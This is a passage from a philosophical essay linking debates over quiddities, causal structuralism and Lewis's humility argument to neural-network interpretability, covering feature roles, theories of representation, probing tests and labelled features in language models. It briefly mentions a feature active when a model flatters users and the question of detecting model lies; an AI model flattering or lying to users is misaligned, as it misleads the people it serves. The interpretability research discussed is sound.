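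Hawthorne isn't persuaded, because similar reasoning would show that the world can't end tomorrow. He adds that causal structuralism wouldn't protect us much from undetectable differences anyway. Suppose there are two kinds of negative charge that would behave differently only in the presence of some property P, which nothing ever has. A structuralist has to count them as two properties, though nobody could detect the difference. A researcher can face a similar problem if two blocks in a network have different effects only when some other neuron takes a value that no input gives it. Unlike a physicist studying the two charges, she can detect the difference by setting that neuron by hand.

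Hawthorne thinks the best argument for structuralism is that we have no reason to posit quiddities, since everything we learn from science about negative charge is about what it does. This argument creates a problem for people who think that causal laws merely summarise patterns in what happens. They need to say what the patterns are patterns of, and they can't answer by describing more causal roles.

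A common objection to structuralism, a version of which Russell raised, is that it is circular, since it defines charge by its effect on force and force by its relation to charge. Hawthorne replies that we can define all the properties at once, by forming a single Ramsey sentence from all the laws of nature and defining charge as whatever fills a certain place in it. But this sentence still contains the word "causes". If we replaced that too, the description would be purely formal and, by Newman's objection, would have almost no content. So the structuralist has to treat causation as something we already understand. Hawthorne thinks this is defensible, because a structure may have a different status from the things that occupy positions in it.

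### Two properties with one role

Hawthorne finds a more serious problem in symmetrical roles. Imagine a world with four properties and three laws.

1. A brings about C.
2. B brings about C.
3. A and B together bring about D.

A and B must be two properties, because having both produces something that having only one does not. But once we replace their names with variables, nothing distinguishes A's role in the laws from B's. If a property's role determines which property it is, A and B should be the same property, yet the third law requires them to be different.

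*Quiddistic Knowledge* (Schaffer 2005) describes a simpler case with only two laws, that F brings about G and that H brings about I. Someone who identifies properties by their places in the Ramsey sentence must say that F is H and G is I, so this world contains two properties and one law. That result is odd but not contradictory, because no law in this world depends on F and H being different.

The structuralist can respond by keeping the names of some properties in the descriptions of causal profiles. B's description might then include bringing about D together with A, which A's description would not include. Hawthorne credits Shoemaker with suggesting this more modest view, but worries that it amounts to accepting quiddities and identifying each one by its relations to the others. In *Realization, Powers, and Property Identity*, Shoemaker (2011) says that his work on how one property realises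 another required only the restricted claim that properties with the same causal profile within a single world are identical. A and B are a counterexample even to this claim, unless their profiles mention each other by name.

Hawthorne prefers a different solution, adapted from Lewis's discussion of twins. Lewis said that he could have been the first-born or the second-born of a pair of twins, and he counted these as two possibilities for himself within one possible world containing both twins. Likewise, being A and being B could be two possibilities for a property within one world. The structuralist can then allow two properties to share a role, as long as no two worlds differ only in which property has which role. This requires counterpart theory, on which nothing exists in more than one world, and what could have happened to a thing depends on similar things in other worlds. Hawthorne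 thinks that anyone who accepts symmetrical roles but rejects counterpart theory has to accept quiddities.

Schaffer objects that counterpart theory suits people better than properties. A person exists only once, but charge is in many places at many times, so it's hard to see why it couldn't also be in many worlds. He also thinks whether something is a perfect copy of a red cube should depend only on that thing and the cube. But if properties in different worlds correspond partly by their roles, whether it is a perfect copy also depends on the laws of nature.

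Networks can contain symmetrical roles too. Let two neurons, U and V, both compute max(0, X1 − X2), and let a third neuron add their outputs. When X1 is 1 and X2 is 0, the third neuron receives 2. Holding either U or V at 0 reduces this to 1, and holding both at 0 reduces it to 0. U and V are two neurons, but they have the same role, as do B1 and B2 in the four-input circuit if we don't name the inputs. We can still distinguish U from V, because their weights are in different places in the file and in memory. But if A and B are fundamental properties, there may be no further description that distinguishes them.

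### Lewis's argument

In "Ramseyan Humility", published posthumously in 2009, Lewis argued that we can never find out which fundamental properties fill the roles that physics describes.

1. Let T be the true and complete theory of fundamental physics. T has names for the fundamental properties, but the rest of our language, O, refers to them only as whatever fills certain roles. O can express every possible observation.
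2. In the actual world, exactly one set of properties realises T.
3. T and its Ramsey sentence imply the same sentences of O. Our evidence for T consists of its successful predictions, so it supports the Ramsey sentence equally well.
4. We can exchange fundamental properties, or replace them with others of the same category, and the result is always a possible world. (Magnitudes and relations are examples of categories.)
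5. The result is a different possible world from the one we started with.
6. The Ramsey sentence could therefore be true with different properties in the roles, and no observation could tell us which of these worlds is ours.
7. So we can't know which properties fill the roles.

Lewis gives two ways of constructing the other worlds. In the permutation argument, two actual properties swap causal roles. Assume for simplicity that mass and charge are fundamental and belong to the same category. In the permuted world, everything that has mass here has charge, and vice versa, and the laws differ to match. Mass there makes like particles repel each other. Physicists in that world write the same textbooks as ours and get the same readings, but their word "charge" refers to mass.

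In the replacement argument, a property from outside the theory takes over a role. This property may be an idler, which some actual things have but which plays no part in the laws, or an alien, which nothing in the actual world has. Philosophers often call the property that replaces mass "schmass".

The two arguments have slightly different conclusions. Leuenberger (2010) explains in *Humility and Constraints on O-Language* that permutation is meant to show that we don't know which actual property plays which role, and replacement that we don't know which fundamental properties exist. Permutation doesn't use alien properties, so it should appeal more to philosophers who doubt that there are any. But it needs at least two properties in the same category to exchange.

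Lewis's conclusion did not trouble him. "Who ever promised me that I was capable in principle of knowing everything?" he asked. Physicists can still discover that something fills the charge role and learn everything it does.

### Kant's version

Lewis took up the subject after reading Rae Langton's *Kantian Humility* (1998), which defends an unusual interpretation of Kant in which things in themselves are ordinary things considered with their intrinsic properties, those they could have even if nothing else existed. We learn about things only when they affect us, which they do through their causal powers. On Langton's reading, these powers don't follow from the intrinsic properties, since God could have combined the same intrinsic properties with different powers. So we can't know the intrinsic properties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humility Regarding Intrinsic Properties*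 lists a "receptivity argument" among the main arguments for this conclusion, separately from Lewis's.

The argument is simpler than Lewis's because it doesn't need a final physics or a theory of how words get their meanings. But its last step seems too quick, because the connection between smoke and fire could also have been different, and yet we can learn from smoke that there is a fire. A Kantian can answer that we have seen fires as well as smoke, whereas nobody has ever observed an intrinsic property apart from its effects. That answer seems fair, but it makes the argument depend on how we can learn about causes we never observe directly, which is also what Lewis and Schaffer disagree about.

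### Which premises the critics reject

Causal structuralists deny that exchanging properties always gives a possible world. If charge is essentially what makes like particles repel, it can't take over the role of mass. Schaffer replies that a badly informed scientist could believe that like charges attract, and that we can imagine what she believes. The structuralist can say that we are imagining a different property, "schmarge", whose instances "schmattract". Schaffer compares this with insisting that donkeys can't possibly talk, and that anyone who imagines a talking donkey is imagining some other animal. He thinks both claims need an independent argument.

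Hawthorne's preferred version of structuralism can accept that the exchange describes a possibility, but it denies that the result is a different world. On this view, Lewis has described one world twice, so we are not ignorant of which world is ours.

Leuenberger accepts neither of these replies for the purpose of his paper, and attacks Lewis's assumptions about language. He argues that Lewis needs an unstated premise, that the truth of anything we can say in O depends only on the pattern in which fundamental properties occur, not on which properties they are. Lewis gives no real argument for this premise, and it is hard to reconcile with his refusal to restrict O to simple descriptions of what we observe. Schwarz, in *Lewis's argument for Humility*, mentions a possible counterexample. If water must contain hydrogen, hydrogen must contain protons, and protons must have mass, then there is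 no water in a world where schmass has replaced mass, and we would rule that world out by discovering water.

But as Schwarz notes, we plausibly know water only by its role too. In the world with schmass, people would find something that filled lakes and quenched thirst, and call it "water". So the example may refute Lewis's premise about language without giving us the knowledge he says we lack.

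Schwarz also criticises the step from implication to evidence. "I have a hand" and "I have something" logically imply the same sentences in a language without the word "hand", but only the first predicts that I have a limb. T and its Ramsey sentence might therefore imply the same sentences of O without making the same predictions. Evidence can also make a theory more probable even if the theory does not imply it. These look like gaps in what Lewis wrote, but Schwarz thinks a more natural argument for humility is somewhat convincing. On this argument, we know mass only as whatever fills the mass role, and we learn from experiments only that something fills it.

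Schaffer agrees with Lewis that quiddities exist and that we can't distinguish the actual world from one in which they have swapped causal roles, but he denies that this prevents us from knowing them. A person can't distinguish ordinary life from a sufficiently realistic dream, yet few philosophers conclude that she doesn't know she has hands. Schaffer calls doubt about quiddities "external world skepticism writ small", and argues that any answer to skepticism about the external world also answers doubt about quiddities. Someone who thinks knowledge requires only a reliable method can say that physicists' measurements are reliable. Someone who thinks we perceive the external world directly can say that we perceive charge when we put a finger in an electrical socket.

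He adds that declaring the alternatives impossible would not help. Suppose charge disobeys Coulomb's law and all the evidence to the contrary is an enormous practical joke. Even if a structuralist calls this metaphysically impossible, because charge is essentially what obeys the law, we would still need a reason to think we are not the victims of such a joke.

According to Schwarz, in *Quiddistic Knowledge, Quiddistic Belief*, Langton and Schaffer both argued that the standard replies to scepticism also apply to scepticism about quiddities. Schwarz thinks they both miss that the ordinary sceptic calls a belief we hold unjustified, such as the belief that certain neurons in the visual cortex respond to horizontal lines, whereas if quidditism is true, we don't even have beliefs about which intrinsic nature fills the charge role. Alastair Wilson, in a talk on Schaffer's argument, also holds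 that doubt about quiddities is much harder to avoid than doubt about the external world, but he thinks quidditists can accept this doubt and that parsimony is a stronger objection to their view.

The two kinds of doubt do seem to differ in how they bear on explanation. We might reject the dream because ordinary objects explain our experience better, but charge doesn't explain a meter reading better than another property in exactly the same role would. Schaffer concedes in a note that a world in which quiddities have permanently traded roles need not be more complicated than ours, so an explanatory reply to doubt about quiddities may have to rely on a preference for the beliefs we already have. In another note he considers the view that knowledge is always knowledge of one thing rather than another. On that view, we can know that our world is actual rather than one with a different structure,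 but not rather than one in which only the quiddities differ. Lewis could accept nearly all of this, and the remaining dispute is partly about whether to call what we have "knowing which property it is".

### Three realisers of one role

Lewis, Hawthorne and Schaffer wrote about properties in general, not neural networks, so applying their arguments to B2 extends their work. In a network, at least three things could count as what fills B2's role. One is a pattern of activations that a researcher can print, such as the values of the third and fourth neurons in the hand-built network's first layer.

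The computer stores the numbers in some physical form, often as electric charge in a memory chip. An engineer with suitable equipment can also measure this. The same activations can have very different physical realisers on two kinds of chip, or when someone works through the network with a pencil. Even on one computer, the software may store an activation in a different place the next time the network runs.

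Physical magnitudes such as charge may also have natures beyond what they do. Lewis's argument applies only at this level, because it concerns fundamental properties. Activations and voltages are not fundamental, and neither is being red or metallic. If our ignorance about charge means that we don't really know what B2 is, the same is true of ordinary objects such as kettles. So we can't use his argument to show that a network's features have natures hidden from interpretability researchers in particular.

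Someone can also be a quidditist about charge and still think that being B2 is nothing more than having the right causes and effects. Lewis similarly defined mental states by their causal roles but believed in quiddities. Hawthorne restricts causal structuralism to natural properties, and most features are not natural properties, so his arguments don't directly show whether features have quiddities.

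### Exchanging two neurons

Networks have a symmetry that resembles the one in Lewis's permutation argument. If we exchange two neurons in the same layer along with all their weights, the network computes the same function. Here is the exchange for the first and third neurons of the hand-built network.

| Neuron | Weights from X1, X2, X3, X4 | Weights to the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| First, before | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 1, 0 |
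| Third, before | 0, 0, 1, −1 | −1, 1, 0, 1 |
| First, after | 0, 0, 1, −1 | −1, 1, 0, 1 |
| Third, after | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 1, 0 |

On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the first neuron has the value 1 before the exchange, and the third has it afterwards. The second layer has the values 1, 0, 1, 0 in both cases, so the output is the same. Four neurons can be ordered in 24 ways, and a layer of 16 in about 21 trillion.

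If the exchange only renames the neurons in a diagram, it changes nothing in the network, but if it rewrites the file of weights, it changes something physical. Quidditists and structuralists can agree on both points. After the weights are rewritten, a fault in one part of the memory may damage a different comparison than before, and an old instruction to set the first neuron to 0 interferes with the second pair of inputs. We can describe all of these differences in terms of causes and effects. Charge still plays the role of charge throughout, so the exchange does not swap any quiddities.

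Exchanging neurons is more like exchanging individuals. Some philosophers believe that each individual has a "thisness", or haecceity, so that two worlds could differ only in which individual is which. Lewis denied this, although he accepted the corresponding claim about properties. The duplicate neurons U and V are the clearest possible case in a network, because exchanging their weights leaves every number in the file unchanged. If U is just whichever neuron occupies a certain position, there is nothing to exchange. Anyone who says that U and V have traded places must think a neuron is more than its position and weights, and there seems to be no reason to think so.

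We would have to exchange charge with some other magnitude throughout the universe, and adjust the laws so that everything behaved as before, to produce a difference that only quidditists recognise. Every memory chip would then realise the same activations through a different property. A quidditist would say that B2 has a different ultimate realiser in that world, whereas a structuralist would say that we have described our own world again with the names changed. They would agree about the result of every interchange intervention.

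### Directions, lengths and overlaps

Researchers can measure a feature's direction, how far the activations move along it, and how much it overlaps with other features. These geometric properties go beyond B2's role in the four-input algorithm, which includes none of them. It is less clear whether they go beyond B2's role in the network, and so whether they reveal what the feature is like in itself.

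Take a layer with two coordinates and two features, whose directions are

u = (1, 0)

v = (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose two features have directions u and v, both of length 1, and their overlap, the cosine of the angle between them, is 0.6. A later neuron reads the first feature with weights w = (1, 0). Moving the activations one unit along u changes the neuron's weighted sum by 1, and moving them one unit along v changes it by 0.6. Because the directions overlap, the second feature interferes with a neuron that reads the first.

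We can now choose new coordinates in which

u′ = (1, 0)

v′ = (0, 1).

The two directions are perpendicular, so their overlap is 0. To keep the computation the same, we also have to rewrite the later neuron's weights as w′ = (1, 0.6). The second feature then still changes its total by 0.6. The angle has changed but the interference hasn't, so the angle alone didn't determine it. Lengths are similar, because we can double a feature's length and halve the weights that read it. (This works exactly where one layer passes on weighted sums and the next takes weighted sums of them. Functions such as ReLU restrict which coordinates we can use.)

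The original geometry still isn't arbitrary, because directions and lengths describe how strongly a feature involves each of the network's neurons. They can also affect how the network changes with further training. Gradient descent will usually change a network differently depending on the coordinates in which its weights are written, even if the starting function is the same. A researcher who knows the geometry may therefore be able to predict things about training or interference that she couldn't predict from the algorithm.

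Facts about the geometry of features are still facts about how numbers in the network depend on each other, or would after a change. The angle between two features isn't an angle between any two things on the chip. It seems best to count geometry as a more detailed description of structure. Physical shape may be harder to classify, because philosophers often treat it as a property that explains what a thing can do without itself being a power. *Dispositional and categorical properties, and Russellian Monism* argues that nearly everything of scientific interest lies between pure dispositions and properties with no dispositional side. Geometry could belong in that middle ground without revealing a quiddity.

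### Consciousness

Russellian monists think that the natures of physical magnitudes constitute consciousness or help to produce it. They build on Russell's view that we know the qualities of our own perceptions directly. If they are right, two systems with the same causal roles might differ in whether they have any experience, and no test of a network's features could show the difference. Majeed (2016) examines a related exception that Lewis allowed to his own argument. If every fundamental property were a quality of experience, and having an experience showed us which quality it was, we could identify some of the properties that fill the roles in physics. A functionalist would reply to the monists that pain depends on its causal role. Hawthorne asks us to imagine that God replaces the quiddity underlying a woman's pain but leaves all its causes and effects alone. She would still believe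 that she was in pain, and would still wince and complain. Hawthorne thinks it is still an open question whether her pain has gone without her noticing or was never tied to that quiddity. The functionalist's description seems more natural, because the alternative requires her to be wrong about whether she is in pain. Even if the monists are right, it doesn't follow that neural networks lack experience. Brains and memory chips both depend on charge, and monists would still have to explain why its nature produces experience in one and not the other.

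## Whether causal role settles what a feature represents

Even if a feature has no nature beyond its causal role, its role inside the network may not settle what it represents. In the four-input circuit, B2 represents whether two faces have the same expression if A3 and A4 stand for faces, and whether two arrows point the same way if those inputs stand for arrows. An engineer could build both versions by connecting identical circuits to different cameras.

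The circuit doesn't even determine whether B2 represents sameness. Suppose the camera sends 1 to A3 for a smile but 1 to A4 for a frown. B2 is still 1 exactly when A3 and A4 are equal, but they are now equal when one face is smiling and the other is frowning, so a B2 of 1 means that the expressions differ. We would also have to interpret the output differently, but nothing inside the circuit has changed.

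In each case B2 stays the same, but what it represents changes. We can call B2's causes and effects within the circuit its narrow role. Its wide role also includes the faces that affect the camera and what the machine does with the answer. These examples show that a feature's narrow role doesn't settle what it represents, but its wide role still might.

### Roles that extend into the world

Conceptual role semantics is the view that a state gets its content from how it interacts with other states. This works well for a word such as "and". If a system accepts "p and q" exactly when it accepts both p and q, it seems to need nothing more to mean conjunction by "and". Ned Block defended a view of this kind in 1986. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) reports recent suggestions that conceptual role semantics could explain how the states of language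 models have meaning.

A version that includes only causal relations within the network can't settle whether a feature represents faces or arrows. Harding describes two ways to extend it. A two-factor account keeps the role inside the network and adds a separate theory, such as a causal one, of what the states refer to. A "long-armed" account extends the role itself to things in the world. Block argued that long-armed accounts reduce to two-factor ones. The choice makes little difference to the engineer, because either way she has to find out what feeds the inputs. She can show the camera a smile, then a frown, and see whether A3 changes.

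This is harder with a language model that only takes in and produces text. Harding reports that Mollo and Millière think such a model can represent things beyond language only if its task involves the world, and that current methods of tuning encourage tasks of this kind. For example, if people reward a model for correct answers about Paris, the reward depends on what Paris is like and not only on which words usually occur together.

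Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that on the most popular theories, content depends on a system's environment. In Hilary Putnam's 1975 example, another planet has a different substance, XYZ, that looks and behaves just like water. When a person there says "water", she refers to XYZ, even if she is exactly like one of us on the inside.

Chalmers thinks that mental states also have narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the system, and that narrow content may be enough for many interpretability purposes. If we don't know what is in the environment, we can use a description such as "the clear liquid around here". For B2, the description might be "the last two inputs have the same value", which fits all three machines. This description lets us predict what the circuit will do with given inputs, but it doesn't tell us whether a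 machine is comparing people's faces.

The facts that narrow content leaves out are still causal. An investigator could trace the roles of the camera, the faces in front of it and the network's training, but not by reading the weights. A quiddity, by contrast, would make no difference to any cause or effect, inside the network or outside. The example of faces and arrows doesn't support the claim that only conscious systems have real content or the claim that consciousness depends on quiddities, though someone could still argue for both.

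### Correlation and training history

Many theories of content rely on information, use or both. In Chalmers's account, information concerns a state's causes and use concerns its effects. On informational theories, a state represents what it correlates with, and on causal theories, it represents whatever normally causes it. On teleological theories, content depends instead on the correlations that held while evolution or learning was shaping the system.

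These theories can disagree about a network that someone has moved to a new task. Suppose the engineer trains a network on shapes and faces, then connects it to the camera for arrows without changing any weights.

| Account | Evidence about faces and arrows | What B2 represents after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual role, narrow | None, because the circuit is the same | Only that two input values match |
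| Conceptual role, wide | What feeds the inputs and what the output controls | Arrows |
| Informational | What B2 correlates with in present use | Arrows |
| Selection or learning history | Which correlation explains why training kept these weights | Faces, at least until further training |

Present correlations are easy to measure, but there are too many of them. In the machine for faces, B2 correlates with whether the expressions match, whether the mouths match, whether two patches of the camera's sensor receive similar patterns of light, and whether A3 equals A4. If B2 represents only one of these, we can't tell which from correlation alone.

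Training history narrows down what a feature could represent. On Nicholas Shea's account, which Harding uses as an illustration, a state represents a condition only if its correlation with that condition helps explain how the system performs a task, and selection or learning has stabilised that performance. Karen Neander's account also appeals to past selection, and Fred Dretske's later work gives learning a similar role. A researcher taking this approach would look at the training data. The patterns of light mattered in training only because they depended on the expressions, which determined the correct answers, and this is a reason to say that B2 represents expressions.

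But a random number generator could produce the same weights by chance. The resulting network would compare faces just as well, yet on a purely historical account its B2 would represent nothing. For language models, it is also unclear which history matters. Harding points out that pre-training and tuning have different objectives, and that it is uncertain whether picking up a task from examples in a prompt counts as the right kind of learning.

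Theorists who appeal to history also disagree about errors. If dim light makes a frown look like a smile, B2 may be 1 even though the expressions differ. Harding says that theorists who follow Neander's 1995 approach usually deny that such cases are misrepresentations, because the environment is at fault and the system is working as it should.

Shea ties correct representation to successful behaviour. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, considers this too strict. Someone who always lines up her map of Toronto in the opposite direction to her compass will reliably get lost, but she still has a map of Toronto. Yetman therefore requires only that the information in a state enable robust behaviour related to what it represents, whether or not that behaviour succeeds.

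We can test this by reversing the circuit's last step, which swaps its "yes" and "no" outputs. The circuit is now wrong on every input, but B2 responds to the same things as before and still affects every output. It would be odd to say that B2 no longer represents whether the faces match, which supports Yetman. However, the reversed circuit correctly computes whether the two relations *differ* on every input. A theory based on success can therefore reach the same conclusion as Yetman's if we can choose the task, but then we need a reason for our choice.

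Williams and colleagues also mention theories on which a state represents something by sharing its structure, as a map does. Newman's argument gives reason to doubt that shared structure is enough, since any collection of the right size has the structure we want under some relation. Considering how the state is used can help here too. Yetman points out that a map carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it but doesn't represent the ink, because nobody uses that information to navigate.

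### Tests for representation

Harding leaves open which of these theories is right. She devises a test for each of the three conditions we applied to B2 (information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation), which philosophers widely accept.

She measures information as

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where Z is the property and h is the state. H(Z) is our uncertainty about the property, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the state. When all sixteen inputs are equally likely, it is as uncertain as a coin toss whether the second pair match, so H(Z) is 1 bit. B2 removes all of this uncertainty and therefore carries 1 bit, while B1 carries none. In the hand-built network, the third neuron alone carries about 0.31 bits, because it settles the question only when it is active. Nobody can usually calculate the amount exactly for a trained network, so Harding relies on probes.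 If a probe predicts the property well on new inputs, little uncertainty can remain.

To test whether a system uses a piece of information, a researcher removes that information, as in amnesic probing, and checks whether the system does worse in the expected way. In the circuit, we can replace B2's value with the result of a coin toss. The circuit then answers correctly only half the time, and it errs exactly when the coin toss gives the wrong value for the second pair.

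Harding credits a referee with an example that shows why the pattern of errors matters. After "the man with the children", a model assigns 99 per cent probability to "is" and 1 per cent to "are". If an intervention changes these to 50 per cent each, it has probably removed information about grammatical number that the model was using. If the intervention instead makes the model assign 99 per cent to "was" and 1 per cent to "were", the model may do worse at its task, but it still gets the grammatical number right.

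The reversed circuit is a difficult case for this test because the result depends on the task. Replacing B2 with a coin toss raises the circuit's score on the original task from 0 to 50 per cent, so B2 fails the test for that task. It passes for the task of saying whether the relations differ. Harding accepts that her notion of representation is relative to a task, which the researcher specifies in advance.

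The test for misrepresentation starts from a wrong answer. Harding imagines that the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, a researcher changes the activations until the output of every plausible probe moves towards "noun", while trying to keep the probe outputs for other properties the same. If BERT then assigns the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the explanation gains support.

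An interchange intervention doesn't automatically provide this test, because the state it copies from the source run may itself be a misrepresentation. The researcher can treat the copy as a correction only if they already know that the network represented the source input correctly.

The researcher also has to avoid changing information about other properties, and in practice she can check this only for the properties she has thought of. The same activations may carry information about several properties. If she can't change the information about one property without changing the information about another, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which of them the network represents.

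### A mistake or a different algorithm

Suppose a network judges whether two faces have the same expression. With ten possible expressions, there are 100 ordered pairs, and the network answers correctly for 99 of them. But when a smirk comes first and a smile second, it enters the state it normally has for matching faces and answers incorrectly. It seems natural to say that the network has misrepresented a smirk and a smile as the same expression.

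Geiger and colleagues identify a difficulty with this claim. We can define a variable B2* that is 1 when the expressions match and also when a smirk comes before a smile. If we replace B2 with B2* in the neighbour circuit, the new circuit predicts everything the network does, including the wrong answer. Strictly, then, the network implements the new circuit, not the original.

But if the network's state has the content of B2*, it represents the faces accurately, since they do either match or consist of a smirk followed by a smile. On this reading, the network gives a wrong answer because it is following the wrong algorithm. We can explain any other error this way, so if we always prefer the algorithm that fits best, we will never find a misrepresentation.

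We can call the smirk a mistake only if we prefer the simpler circuit even though it is less accurate. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, which would make the simpler circuit an ideal the network approaches. They also suggest that simpler algorithms may generally be better for prediction.

We can check whether further training corrects the network's state. If training on smirks and smiles gives the network its usual state for differing faces, that is some evidence for the simpler circuit. But training penalises only wrong answers, so it may fix the answer elsewhere in the network without correcting this state. If nobody will ever change the weights again, the network has no tendency towards correction, and the standard for what counts as an error has to come from its past training or from the people who use it.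 Past training can't provide that standard if it never included a smirk followed by a smile, because B2 and B2* then always had the same values during training.

Prediction seems more promising, but only if we consider networks other than the original. On the original network, B2* predicts all 100 pairs correctly and B2 predicts 99. Suppose the engineer trains nine more networks from different starting weights, and each gets one pair wrong, a different pair each time. B2 is still right about 99 pairs in each new network, but B2* is right about only 98, because it predicts the first network's mistake and misses the new one. B2, the simpler circuit, is then the better guide to what such networks learn, though B2* would be better if all ten networks confused a smirk with a smile.

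Simplicity doesn't always favour the algorithm we had in mind, either. Suppose the third neuron in the hand-built network breaks and stays at 0. The fourth neuron is still active when X4 is larger than X3, so the network registers a difference for the values 0, 1 but a match for 1, 0. It now gives the wrong answer on four of the sixteen inputs. We could say that it misrepresents 1, 0 as a match. But the rule "X3 is at least as large as X4" describes its state exactly, and is about as simple as "X3 equals X4". An engineer who knows about the broken neuron will say that the network has a faulty detector of sameness rather than a working detector of order, because she knows what the network was like before the fault.

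### Choosing a label

The same problem arises whenever researchers name a feature. A researcher who has tested B2 with only one photograph of a smile and one of a frown may call it "same expression", but two other labels fit her results equally well.

| Second pair | Same expression | Same photograph | Mouths curve the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same smile twice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The smile and the frown | No | No | No |
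| Two different people smiling | Yes | No | Yes |
| A smile and a grimace with raised corners | No | No | Yes |

The last two rows distinguish the three labels. Recording B2 on these pairs would show which property it tracks. The researcher should also copy B2's value into other runs to find out whether the network uses it in the same way on the new photographs. Harding recommends intervening on inputs where properties that usually occur together occur separately.

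A feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet is labelled "Golden Gate Bridge". Chalmers describes evidence for this label from both information and use. Passages and pictures of the bridge activate the feature, and when researchers amplified it, Claude talked obsessively about the bridge. But other bridges can activate it too. The feature might represent only the Golden Gate Bridge, in which case these activations are errors, or it might represent something broader, such as famous bridges or large red ones, in which case they are correct. Testing it with pictures of famous grey bridges and obscure red ones would help identify the broader category, but wouldn't by itself establish whether the weaker responses are errors, which is the problem of B2* again.

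Chalmers has a different worry about the label "sycophancy", which is given to a feature that is active when the model is being sycophantic. A person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept, so the feature might correspond to a way of behaving rather than a concept. One could test this by comparing the feature's activity when the model reads a neutral description of a flatterer and when it flatters a user. A feature for the concept should respond to the description, but a feature for the behaviour need not.

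Researchers have already run some of the tests this kind of doubt calls for on representations of truth. According to Williams and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to detect from a model's activations whether statements were true, and described this as extracting the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that the probes often relied on something that correlated with truth in the training set but not elsewhere. Marks and Tegmark responded with new datasets and interventions. When they changed activations along the directions they had found, the models treated false statements as true and vice versa.

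These results support the label "truth" much better than the original probes did, but other labels, such as "what people usually say", remain possible. Testing the feature on popular misconceptions and on true statements that most people reject would distinguish this label from truth, provided that the model has learned the facts. If it hasn't, a mismatch between the feature and the truth might only mean that the model represents something false as true.

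### Beliefs, goals and concepts

Researchers need to know which proposition a system's active concepts form, and even a correct list of those concepts may not show this. Chalmers points out that if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the system's attitude to a proposition, because a system that believes lenders often refuse loans to some group is very different from one that has this as a goal. Chalmers calls the attempt to find out such things propositional interpretability. Its long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes.

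Part of the problem is how a network combines concepts. "Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France" contains the same names and countries as the sentence with the countries swapped, so a model must represent more than the names and countries to tell the two apart. Feng and colleagues used separate probes for names and countries, and another to detect which name goes with which country. This last probe uses a part of the activations in which the vectors for a name and its country share their values. Together, the probes let them read off whole propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy, but only for a few prepared types of statement.

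Attitudes are a separate problem, since a belief and a goal can have the same content. Chalmers thinks that even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal that it be 70, in an undemanding sense that doesn't require a mind. Suppose an engineer overwrites the stored reading with 75. The heater switches off, as it would if the room were already at 75. If she overwrites the target with 75 instead, the heater runs until the room reaches 75. Both states have the content that the room is at 75 degrees, but they have different roles, and a simple intervention distinguishes them.

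By this standard, B2 is closer to a belief than to a goal. The faces affect B2, and B2 affects the answer, but the circuit does nothing to make the faces match. A machine whose goal was to make the faces match might keep asking people to smile until the faces matched.

Researchers have made more progress with beliefs than with goals in language models. Training a probe for a belief-like state requires statements known to be true or false. Chalmers notes that it isn't obvious how to extend this to goals without independent information about which goals a system has. Editing methods give evidence about how a model uses a state, but the states they change may be narrower than beliefs. After an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, a model may advise a tourist to fly to Rome to see it, but not name the Eiffel Tower when asked which tower is in Rome. Someone who believed the tower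 was in Rome would usually name it as well.

Williams and colleagues describe a proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein that makes belief a matter of degree. The better a state satisfies Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief. This seems right for the edited model, whose new state guides some of the answers that a belief would guide but not others. How far a state counts as a belief also matters for detecting lies, since on the usual definition a liar says something she doesn't believe. If a model says something false while playing a character, a probe might correctly indicate that the model represents the statement as false. To decide whether the model is lying, a researcher would also have to know whether it is asserting the statement or only speaking as the character.
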